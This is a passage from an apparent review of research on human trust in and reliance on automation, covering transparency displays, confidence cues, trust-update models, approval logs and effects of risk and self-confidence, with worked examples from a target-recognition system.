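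These results don't show whether transparency helps operators catch the system's mistakes. To test that, researchers have to count how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, did this with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and it was right 75% of the time. The simpler of two displays showed how the aid weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

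The fuller display made students faster, lowered their workload and slightly raised their trust. They accepted 91% of correct recommendations, compared with 86% with the simpler display, but rejected about the same share of wrong ones (73% and 72%). Over 100 missions, that means about 86.5 correct choices instead of 82.5, almost entirely because students accepted more good advice. Yet the fuller display contained the evidence needed to spot the aid's mistakes. For example, if the aid had overlooked the rain, its chart had no rain symbol.

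Other experiments with similar tasks mostly agree. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, greater transparency led people to accept correct advice more often (94% of the time, up from 88%), but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

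### Showing the system's confidence

Showing the aid's confidence is a simple form of transparency, because the operator can tell from one number or word that a recommendation is doubtful. About half of the students in the 2024 experiment saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew this meant 90% and 60%, and the figures were accurate. They accepted more advice when confidence was high and less when it was low, but on average they did no better than students who did not see it.

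Knowing the aid's confidence could have helped the students choose correctly more often. In practice missions without the aid, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. Half of the aid's recommendations were high-confidence, and 90% of those were correct. Accepting all the high-confidence recommendations and working out the rest by hand would have given about 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 83% = 86.5% correct choices. Based on the rates that Tatasciore and colleagues report, students who saw confidence with the simpler display got only about 83% right, partly because they rejected 11% of the correct high-confidence recommendations.

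Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from displayed confidence. Their participants steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using advice from an aid called Caskade. In the experiment on confidence, 56 students each handled 40 encounters, and half saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation. These students followed 75.3% of the advice to turn, while the others followed 72.2%. They rated their trust at 7.2 out of 10, while the others rated it at 8.1. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the ships passed no further apart when confidence was shown.

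The percentages may be part of the problem. Caskade showed 65% to 69% on the hardest encounters, where it was right 58% of the time, and 75% to 80% on the easiest, where it was always right. The percentages it showed therefore varied by 15 points, while its accuracy varied by 42. The students may also have been able to tell which encounters were hard. Across both groups, they followed 81% of the advice on easy encounters and 64% on hard ones.

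In an earlier experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues tested a different kind of transparency by explaining beforehand that Caskade took into account the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, as well as safety and efficiency. Those rules generally favour turning right. When Caskade correctly advised a left turn, students followed it 61% of the time, compared with 48% in a 2020 experiment without the explanation. They also followed its wrong advice less often, 68% of the time instead of 85%. Their reliance seemed better calibrated, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the new algorithm, because the 2020 version of Caskade did not take the rules into account. The figure for wrong advice is also based on only four encounters per student.

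Trust correlated with compliance at 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, the correlation was 0.59 when confidence was displayed and 0.67 when it wasn't. Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low because trust accounts for only about 20% to 45% of the variation in compliance. But the correlations are far from negligible, and they are higher than the average in the meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that the paper cites.

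### When transparency improves calibration

Information improves calibration when it helps operators tell when the system is right and when it is wrong, and they couldn't already do so. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. Pilots who saw its changing confidence were less likely to accept wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many of the pilots who saw it rejected all low-confidence advice. This was a good rule because most of that advice was wrong, but it would do harm if low-confidence advice were usually right.

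Operators also need time to use the information. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to judge each recommendation. A more transparent display improved their accuracy but did not make up for the harm from the shorter limit. The information also has to connect to a decision. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that people studied extra information more closely when the system gave no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when the system gave one.

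An explanation can raise trust by making the system look competent without helping people find its errors. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 but made no difference to how often people accepted the aid's wrong recommendations, which was 71% of the time. In another experiment, 90 people received recommendations for solving traffic-route problems, and those who also saw the system's reasons behaved more complacently. A fluent reason for a wrong answer can be as convincing as one for a right answer, particularly if the operator has no easy way to check it.

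Transparency does neither when operators ignore the information, already know it or are too busy to use it. Boyce's students ignored the projections, and Pharmer's may already have learned from the ships' paths everything that the confidence percentages showed. The Army aviators had several other tasks to attend to. Bobko, Hirshfield, Eloy and several colleagues report more favourable results for trust itself, with transparency leading to calibrated trust and lower workload in a simulated human-agent team.

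A tester can tell which of these effects a display has by testing the same operators with and without it, varying the order and using comparable cases. The table shows how to interpret the results, assuming the system is equally reliable in both runs.

| Trust | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Likely effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down | Same or more | More | Operators catch more errors without losing good advice |
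| Up | More | Same | Operators make better use of good advice but catch no more errors |
| Up | Same | Same | The display only raises trust |
| Up | More | Less | Operators agree more, whatever the advice |
| Same | Same | Same | The display has no visible effect |

The second row describes the 2024 vehicle experiment. Whether the result is good enough depends on how serious the remaining errors would be. It may be fine for choosing a vehicle on a routine search, but much less so if a wrong box can lead to an attack on a farm truck.

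Repeating the prediction test shows whether operators have learned anything from the display. Suppose crew member A, who foresaw two of the 12 failures, foresees eight in a comparable set when the display warns of nets. The tester should then give A a third set with the display off. If A still foresees about eight, A has learned where the system fails. If the number drops back to two, A can read the warning but hasn't learned the weakness, and will be no better prepared when the system meets a net without showing the warning.

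## Tracking how operators judge the system's performance

Perceived performance is the other belief about the system that affects trust. Operators form it mostly by watching the system succeed and fail. A crew member who has seen 50 of the target-recognition system's boxes has seen a small sample of its work, and has probably not noticed every error or given each one the same weight. Their estimate can therefore differ widely from the system's actual reliability. In many experiments on this process, participants report their trust after every trial instead of estimating the system's accuracy, so the results measure perceived performance only indirectly.

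### What one success or failure does to trust

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how trust changed from trial to trial. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then did 40 trials in which they identified which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether their final answer was right. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

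| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust roughly two to four times as much as a success raised it. Part of this difference arises because average trust at the end was about 70 out of 100, which left 70 points to lose and only 30 to gain. As a share of the possible change, failures affected trust only a little more than successes did. An average loss of 4.3 points is about 6% of the possible loss, and an average gain of 1.6 points is about 5% of the possible gain.

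Trust also fell by different amounts after the same error. When the aid was wrong, people who kept their own correct answer lost 3.7 points of trust, while those who followed the aid into a mistake lost 5.0. A crew member may likewise lose less trust over a false box that they caught than over one that sent aircraft after a farm truck.

Operators may also lose more trust when a system fails at a task they find easy than when it fails at a difficult one. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Madhavan and colleagues that found this effect. The picture experiment gives it weak support. Among people who ended up with the wrong answer, the drop after wrong advice was 5.0 points for those who had been right at first and 4.2 for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance (p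 = 0.07). If the effect is real, missing a launcher parked in the open will reduce trust more than missing one under a net, although each counts as one error in the log.

### An update rule worked by hand

A simple rule captures the main pattern. Let *T* be trust on a scale from 0 to 1. After each trial:

> success: *T* rises by 0.1 × (1 − *T*)
>
> failure: *T* falls by 0.2 × *T*

A success moves trust a tenth of the way towards 1, and a failure moves it a fifth of the way towards 0. For example, a crew member might start at 0.50 and see ten boxes, of which only the second is wrong. The first box raises trust by 0.1 × 0.50 to 0.55, and the second lowers it by 0.2 × 0.55 to 0.44. The table compares this run with one in which the only failure comes on trial 9.

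| Trial | Trust if trial 2 fails | Trust if trial 9 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | **0.44** | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.73 | **0.63** |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The system was right 90% of the time in both runs, but trust ended at 0.76 after the early failure and 0.67 after the late one. Average trust over the ten trials, however, was lower with the early failure, at 0.61 compared with 0.67. A tester who asked about trust only at the end would miss this and might conclude that early failures do little harm. If this crew member stops using any system they trust less than 0.45, the early failure ends the run at trial 2, and they never see the eight successes that would have restored their trust.

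Over many trials, trust hovers around the level at which expected gains and losses balance. With reliability *r*, that level is

> *T* = 0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*))

| Reliability | Long-run trust under the rule | Average trust after 40 trials in the picture experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.54 | 57 out of 100 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 74 out of 100 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 82 out of 100 |

If successes and failures moved trust by equal fractions, the long-run levels would be 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The observed averages fall between these levels and the lower ones predicted by doubling the weight of failures, or close to the lower ones, so doubling is reasonable and perhaps slightly too strong. The averages do not show that participants underestimated the aid, because a trust rating of 57 out of 100 does not mean that a participant thought the aid was right 57% of the time.

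### How the rule compares with published models

The rule closely resembles a model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe. In that model, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, with some random variation. The fraction is the same whether the belief has improved or worsened, so failures can affect trust more than successes only if they change the belief more.

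Lee and Moray based an older model on an experiment in which people ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. The model predicts trust from trust on the previous trial, and from the plant's performance and any faults on the current and previous trials. A fault can therefore keep lowering trust after the plant has recovered. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nobody tested why these influences should add up, and that the model applies only where performance and faults can be clearly measured.

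Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, instead keep two running totals, one for good experience and one for bad. Each success adds a fixed amount to the good total, and each failure adds a usually larger amount to the bad one. Predicted trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. Because the totals keep growing, each new trial changes predicted trust less, and it stabilises. Under the simple rule, by contrast, the five-hundredth failure lowers trust by a fifth, just as the first did.

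The two approaches also differ on whether the order of successes and failures matters. Suppose both totals in Guo and Yang's model start at 5, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2. After nine successes and one failure, predicted trust is 14/21, or 0.67, whether the failure came on trial 2 or trial 9. The model was tested on 39 people who each worked with simulated drones for 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. This is good evidence that trust becomes steadier with experience, but not that order is irrelevant.

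Other evidence suggests that the order of trials does matter. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a hidden grid alongside agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the objects they found. Among people whose agent's capability changed from trial to trial, a model that accounted for earlier trials predicted trust better than one that used only the current agent's characteristics. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that recent trials may affect trust more than older ones. If so, a tester should avoid ending every session with the hardest condition.

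Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allow trust to respond differently to good and bad performance. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors and reported when their trust rose or fell. The model compares the recent rate of finding survivors with a benchmark based on the whole session so far. At each step,

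> new trust = *A* × current trust + *B* × performance relative to the benchmark + a constant

The model is called "switched linear" because it switches between sets of values for *A*, *B* and the constant, depending on whether performance is below the benchmark. Further sets keep trust within the scale. For all participants together, *B* was 13.6 when performance was below the benchmark and 11.1 when it was above, so a shortfall moved trust about 1.2 times as far as an equal surplus.

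This average hid large differences between people. Williams and colleagues sorted them into three groups by how their trust carried over from one moment to the next. They called 59% ambivalent, 33% pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8%, or about four people, optimistic. In the pessimistic group, *B* was negative in both ranges, so the model predicts that better performance lowers trust. Pessimism is a poor explanation for that result, which may mean that performance, as the researchers measured it, had little to do with these people's trust.

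Guo and Yang also found three types of people, but different ones: those whose trust followed the researchers' model, those whose trust swung widely, and those who almost never trusted the drones. The types seem to depend on the model and the task, so a tester shouldn't expect to find the same ones among crew members. Williams and colleagues found that models fitted to one person's first session could predict that person's second session poorly. The largest errors were smaller for the pessimistic and optimistic group models than for the individual ones. A tester with one session per operator has too little data to forecast each person's trust.

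### Accuracy thresholds and the number of trials

Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, asked people to estimate a machine's accuracy directly. Thirty participants played quality inspectors in a glass factory. They could not see the glass, only a warning light that came on when an automatic monitor judged it faulty. They passed the glass or examined it, then learned its true condition. After every trial they estimated the monitor's accuracy and their own, and rated their trust. Each person completed 30 trials with each of seven monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

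By trial 5, average trust was already higher for the more accurate monitors, and it did not clearly change between trials 25 and 30. Estimates of accuracy followed the same course. They ended close to the truth for the monitors that were right 70% to 90% of the time, but were off by more than ten percentage points for some of the less accurate ones. Robohub's *building better trust between humans and machines* describes an experiment with a similar pattern, in which people trusted highly reliable aids too little and highly unreliable ones too much, but came closer to the right level with experience.

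Yu and colleagues also report a threshold at 70% accuracy, above which trust rose with use and below which it fell. They estimated this from the curves and did not test it. The update rule suggests why such a threshold might appear and why it could vary with the operator's starting trust. Trust rises when its long-run level for a system is above its starting level. Under the rule, the threshold is 67% reliability for a starting trust of 0.50 and 82% for a starting trust of 0.70. Crew members with high expectations could therefore lose trust in a system that is right 80% of the time, even though people with no expectations would gain trust in it.

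The figure of 25 trials is not universal either. The inspectors learned the correct answer after every decision, and the researchers spread the errors evenly through each block. Operators in the field usually get slower and patchier feedback. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes several small trials. In one, six people took 24 rides in a self-driving pod over three days, and their trust was still rising at the end.

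Steady trust can also rest on too little evidence. A crew member who sees 27 correct results in 30 trials can reasonably estimate the system's accuracy at about 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 97%. If only one image in five is hazy, about six of the 30 will be, so the crew member's trust may settle long before they have seen enough hazy images to judge how well the system handles them.

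### Recovery after failures and takeover requests

Human factors researchers separated failures from planned limits in two driving-simulator experiments published in 2019. Participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway, and they rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. Sometimes the car issued a takeover request, which is a prompt for the driver to take control because the car is approaching a situation it wasn't designed to handle. Some participants also experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

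In the first experiment, with 31 people, trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 in the group that had no malfunction. In the other group, the malfunction reduced trust from 5.7 to 5.1, but it returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre. The groups did not clearly differ at the end of the main drive. The first takeover request caused a smaller dip, from about 5.5 to 5.3, and trust again recovered at once. After a second request, trust fell from about 5.9 to 5.3 and had not recovered by the final rating. That rating is weak evidence of lasting damage because it came only one manoeuvre later and used a longer questionnaire.

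The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether prior information would reduce the loss of trust after a malfunction. Half of the participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. Their trust barely changed when the malfunction occurred, from 5.75 to 5.67, while it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among those without the information. The information didn't noticeably lower trust before the malfunction.

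Each of these groups had only about a dozen people, and the researchers did not directly test whether the two drops differed. The explanation probably mattered more than the practice. Everyone in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction during practice, without being told the cause, and trust still fell when it happened again.

Operators may count something as a failure even when the system is working as designed. When the car recognised its limit and issued a takeover request, as its designers intended, people's trust fell as if it had failed. If a crew member counts every "unable to classify" message as an error and the tester doesn't, their accuracy figures will differ even if both count perfectly. The tester should ask operators what they regard as a failure before comparing figures.

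The timing of a failure affects how quickly trust recovers, and the update rule predicts this effect incorrectly. In two further trials by Proctor, 25 people each took nine short rides in the pod. On one ride it drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres away and lost power. When this happened on the fifth ride, trust fell sharply but had passed its earlier level by the seventh. When it happened on the first ride, trust fell by about the same amount but took around seven rides to return to its starting level. The two groups reported equal trust after the ninth ride.

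The update rule predicts the opposite, because each success raises trust more when trust is low. Proctor suggests that people who had already had four good rides may have seen the failure as a passing glitch. The rule can't account for such interpretations because its only input is whether the system succeeded or failed. The two groups took part in separate trials, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the simulator finding that an explained malfunction does little damage to trust.

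It is not always good for operators' opinion of a system to recover quickly after a failure. Riders who dismissed the pod's failure as a glitch were right if it was one. But crew members who dismiss the system's first failure to detect a launcher under a net are ignoring a real weakness, which will make it miss the next one too.

### Errors that operators miss and accuracy that only seems to change

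All these models assume that operators know whether the system was right. Guo and Yang acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for target recognition. The crew discovers a false box when an aircraft reaches the farm truck, but they may never learn of a missed launcher, because there is no box to check. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and a crew member notices half of its errors. The system then looks 90% accurate to them, and the same update rule gives a long-run trust of 0.82 instead of 0.67.

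The way a system behaves can also affect how well operators think it performs. In an earlier analysis of their search task, Dekarske and colleagues found that people gave higher trust ratings to agents whose search paths were easier to follow. A system that sweeps the picture in rows may therefore seem better than one that jumps to the most likely spots.

Perceived accuracy can change even when the system does not. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reports three experiments with a simulated system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which the system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether the result was right, while others also corrected it by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. Some people in each group believed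 that the system was learning from their feedback.

Average estimates of accuracy fell between the first round and the last, whichever kind of feedback people gave. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting the system lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but this experiment gives only limited support for that. Trust did not clearly differ between the groups, and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). However, people who drew corrections were more likely than the others to say that the system had got worse over time. Believing that the system was learning made no clear difference. Honeycutt and colleagues think that people remember an error more easily when they correct it by hand.

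In the other two experiments, the system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice. Among 144 online workers, estimates of the system's accuracy rose in every round, although its actual accuracy was constant. Estimates also rose among 94 students who saw the rounds in varying orders. Whether people gave feedback, and what kind, made no clear difference.

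Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. Whether an image contains a face is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most and may come to accept the system's reasoning. The highlighted words may also have made the system seem more accurate by giving each answer a plausible reason. This would fit the earlier finding that an explanation raised trust without helping people reject bad advice. But everyone in the text experiments saw the highlights, so the results cannot separate their effect from that of the task. Testers therefore need the log to tell whether the system has changed, because operators' estimates can rise or fall even when it hasn't.

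### What approval logs can and cannot show

Coding agents write and run software for a user. Many of them ask permission before running a command, and the user can examine each request or let the agent proceed without asking. Developers can record the share of actions that users approve without review as a measure of reliance. An increase in this share as users gain experience can have causes other than growing trust.

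The share of users who approve an agent's actions automatically can rise without anyone trusting the agent more. One reason is that dissatisfied users leave. In an invented example, 30 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and 70 check every action. Six months later, 40 of the checkers have given up on the agent and nobody else has changed their habits, so automatic approval has risen from 30% to 50% of the remaining users. Users may also stop reviewing because they are tired of the prompts, or because they have moved the agent to a copy of the project where mistakes are harmless.

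A user who approves an agent's actions without review may still watch it run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. To learn about trust, a developer would need to follow the same users over time, ask them how accurate they think the agent is on particular kinds of task, and record interruptions as well as approvals.

### Comparing operators' estimates with the log

The same approach works for any system whose results a tester can check. At regular intervals, the tester asks the operator a question such as "Of the next 100 boxes the system draws in haze, how many will be right?" and repeats it for clear images. Missed launchers need a separate question, because a system can draw accurate boxes and still miss many launchers. The tester then subtracts the logged accuracy from each estimate and plots the gap over time, with one line per condition.

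Asking operators to report their trust more often makes predictions of it more accurate but interrupts them more. In Guo and Yang's data, the typical prediction error was 0.059 with a report every two trials, 0.072 with one every ten and 0.085 with one every 25. Asking every ten trials instead of every two loses fairly little accuracy and interrupts operators far less.

In each session of the invented example below, a crew member sees 40 boxes on clear images and 10 on hazy ones. The log figures are running totals.

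| After session | Condition | Right in the log | Crew member's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 38 of 40 (95%) | 85% | −10 points |
| 3 | Clear | 114 of 120 (95%) | 90% | −5 points |
| 5 | Clear | 190 of 200 (95%) | 93% | −2 points |
| 1 | Haze | 7 of 10 (70%) | 85% | +15 points |
| 3 | Haze | 18 of 30 (60%) | 82% | +22 points |
| 5 | Haze | 30 of 50 (60%) | 80% | +20 points |

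The gap closes with experience for clear images but not for haze. After one session, the haze gap could have been bad luck, since 7 right out of 10 is compatible with a reliability from 40% to 89%. After five sessions, the confidence interval for haze is 46% to 72%, so an estimate of 80% is clearly too high.

To find out why, the tester needs to know which errors the crew member noticed, for instance by asking them to mark each box they believe was wrong. Suppose they marked 9 of the 20 wrong boxes in haze and none of the right ones. To them, the system was right on 41 of 50, or 82%, which is close to their estimate of 80%. Their estimate is fair given what they saw, so showing them the 11 errors they missed is more useful than telling them to be more sceptical. If they had marked all 20 and still estimated 80%, the problem would be how they weigh failures, and the tester should check whether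 they had dismissed some as glitches.

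## Testing across situations: risk, difficulty and self-confidence

Crew members may accept most of the target-recognition system's boxes on a training range and far fewer when a false report could get someone killed, although the system works equally well in both places. A situation can change reliance by changing trust, or it can change reliance directly and leave trust as it was. Self-confidence and perceived risk affect reliance through trust in Hoff and Bashir's framework, but directly in Lee and See's.

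### Telling the two routes apart

A tester can separate the routes by measuring trust and reliance in each situation. In the invented example below, two crews of 12 use the system in thin haze, first when an error has minor consequences and then when it has serious ones.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A: trust (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Crew A: boxes accepted without a check | 80% | 50% |
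| Crew B: trust (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Crew B: boxes accepted without a check | 80% | 50% |

A log of accepted boxes would show no difference between the crews, but the trust scores suggest that risk affected crew A's behaviour directly and crew B's at least partly through trust.

To estimate how much of the change in reliance was due to trust, the tester needs to know how much reliance varies with trust when risk is constant. Suppose that, at each level of risk, operators who trust the system one point more accept 10 percentage points more boxes. Crew B's 1.3-point drop in trust then accounts for about 13 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 17 appear to be a direct effect of risk. For crew A, if individual changes in trust have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −0.86 to +0.66. Even a drop of 0.86 would account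 for only about 9 of the 30 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that trust causes operators' differences in reliance, but operators who trust the system more may also be less confident in their own eyesight. A stronger test would change only trust. The tester could show half of the operators the system's record, keep the risk the same and see how much reliance changes.

The wording of the trust questions can also make the routes hard to tell apart. Operators may feel less "comfortable relying" on the system, in TOAST's wording, because more is at stake. Their estimate of how many of the next 100 boxes will be right should not change for that reason, so both measures are worth collecting.

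Crew A's pattern can be reasonable. Under the cost rule, checking by hand in thin haze is worthwhile once an error loses the crew more than 20 minutes of search. If an error loses 10 minutes at low risk and 50 at high risk, the crew should accept the boxes at low risk and check them at high risk. Crew A was right to keep the same trust in an unchanged system, but should have cut its reliance further. Crew B's trust fell even though the system had not got worse.

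### Experiments on risk

Trust may have more influence on behaviour when risk is high. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) proposed that trust can mediate an effect on behaviour only if operators face a clear choice and something is at risk. They gave 88 people a simulated flight task and a second task with a signalling system, which was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Half of the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. For some, the system's errors were mostly false alarms, and for the others they were mostly missed events.

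False alarms affected compliance, which is whether people acted on a signal, while misses affected whether people took no action when the system gave no signal. Chancey and Handley call this second behaviour reliance, a narrower meaning than the word has in the chain.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a middle step, much like the calculation for crew B. Trust accounted for some of the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured trust accounting for none of the effect of misses. Chancey's *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, adds that people trusted the more reliable systems more. A missed launcher could therefore lower a crew member's trust and also make them search the picture themselves, without the lower trust causing the searching.

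Chancey and Handley also examined trust in the system's performance, process and purpose separately. These parts of trust mediated effects of false alarms only in the high-risk group. That fits their proposal, but each combination of risk and error type had only about 22 people, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link at low risk. The general claim that trust explains responses to a system also needs caution, because Chancey (2013), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, had already concluded that other variables may predict those responses better.

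In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied risk by putting more money at stake in some decisions than in others. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with advice from an imperfect aid, and could pay to check the advice with a calculator. When more money was at stake, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

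Participants could have done all this without trusting the aid any less. Suppose the aid is wrong 20% of the time, a check costs 5 cents and always reveals any error, and an error costs either 10 cents or a dollar. Accepting the advice unchecked loses an average of 2 cents when an error costs 10 cents and 20 cents when it costs a dollar, so a sensible person checks only in the second case. Loft and colleagues set out to study decisions, checking and workload, not trust, so their results cannot show whether risk changed behaviour by lowering trust or without affecting it.

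The experiment also tested transparency by showing one group more of the aid's workings than the other. The more transparent display did not make decisions more accurate. People who had it checked less and, unlike the other group, did not take longer over high-risk decisions. Less checking at high risk is a reason for testers to look closely at the wrong advice that operators accepted, since average accuracy could stay the same while the most serious errors became more common.

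### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who can choose between automatic and manual control has to judge both the system and their own ability. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in its automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling it by hand. The main finding, which John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, was that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise.

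Lee's trial-by-trial statistical model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in operators' use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. Trust and self-confidence explain only part of this variation, because the model also included each operator's lasting bias towards automatic or manual control. These biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

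Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned the comparison into a model of how preferences build up. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about what they can do by hand, just as trust follows their belief about the automation. In simplified form, the preference for automatic control changes as follows:

> new preference = (1 − *a*) × old preference + *a* × (trust − self-confidence) + random variation

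Operators switch to automatic control when the preference rises above one threshold, and to manual control when it falls below another. Suppose *a* is 0.2, the thresholds are +0.2 and −0.2, and an operator using manual control has a preference of −0.4. Their trust then jumps to 0.8 while their self-confidence is 0.4. Ignoring random variation, the preference rises gradually towards +0.4 and passes +0.2 only at the seventh step. A tester who changes the conditions every few images may therefore see no change in reliance, even though the operator's views have changed.

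In later experiments, the difference between trust and self-confidence still predicts whether people use automation, but much more weakly. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people could turn an aid on or off. In the third, 86 people looked for a hostile ship among several moving ones. Trust minus self-confidence correlated with use of the aid at 0.32, self-confidence alone at −0.28 and trust alone at 0.12. The difference accounts for about 10% of the variation in use, only slightly more than self-confidence alone. Patton also describes a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which the aid was always present, so people decided only whether to follow it. In that experiment, trust mattered and self-confidence did not.

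Self-confidence is a poor guide to skill. In Patton's third experiment, it correlated at only 0.34 with how well people did without the aid. In the second, people's unaided accuracy had almost no relationship with how often they turned the aid on (a correlation of 0.007). Testers need to measure both self-confidence and skill, because a crew member who overrides the aid's good boxes may be overestimating their own eyesight.

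Subtracting one rating from the other can produce a less reliable measure. If trust and self-confidence ratings each have a reliability of 0.8, have equal variance and correlate at 0.5, their difference has a reliability of only (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. To avoid the subtraction, Patton asked people whether they or the automation were better at the task, but their answers predicted use of the automation less well, with a correlation of 0.24.

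The difference between the trust and self-confidence ratings is also the same for someone who scores 6 on both as for someone who scores 2 on both. Lee and See cite a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, combined with low self-confidence, increased drivers' workload. It is safer to report the two ratings separately and enter both in the analysis.

### Whether harder problems increase reliance

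Many researchers expect operators to rely on a system more when the task gets harder, and Patton cites several experiments with always-present aids that found this. The evidence supports this expectation less when operators can switch the system on and off. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control harder, even when staying in manual led to catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults disabled the automatic control.

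Patton's first experiment also found no clear effect of difficulty on reliance. About 150 students matched package codes while watching a truck fill up, and they could turn on an alert for the truck. Harder codes cut matching accuracy from 93% to 81%, but between 55% and 60% of students turned on the alert whether the codes were easy or hard. Their confidence in handling the truck by hand hardly changed, perhaps because only the matching task got harder.

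The ship experiments made the automated task itself harder. In one, 50 people worked with between five and 20 ships. Their use of the aid did not differ clearly across the four levels, although it was higher with 20 ships (63%) than with five (52%). In the third experiment, use of the aid rose from 45% with two ships to 78% with 15. Among the people who made the choice at both levels, average trust stayed the same (3.20 and 3.21) while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. This is an example of the direct route, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected.

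Increasing the number of ships from 15 to 28 lowered accuracy again, from 56% to 49%, but self-confidence barely changed and use rose only to 83%, an increase that could be due to chance. Difficulty seems to increase reliance mainly when operators notice that they are doing worse. It may also have some effect of its own, because the number of ships still predicted use after Patton controlled for self-confidence.

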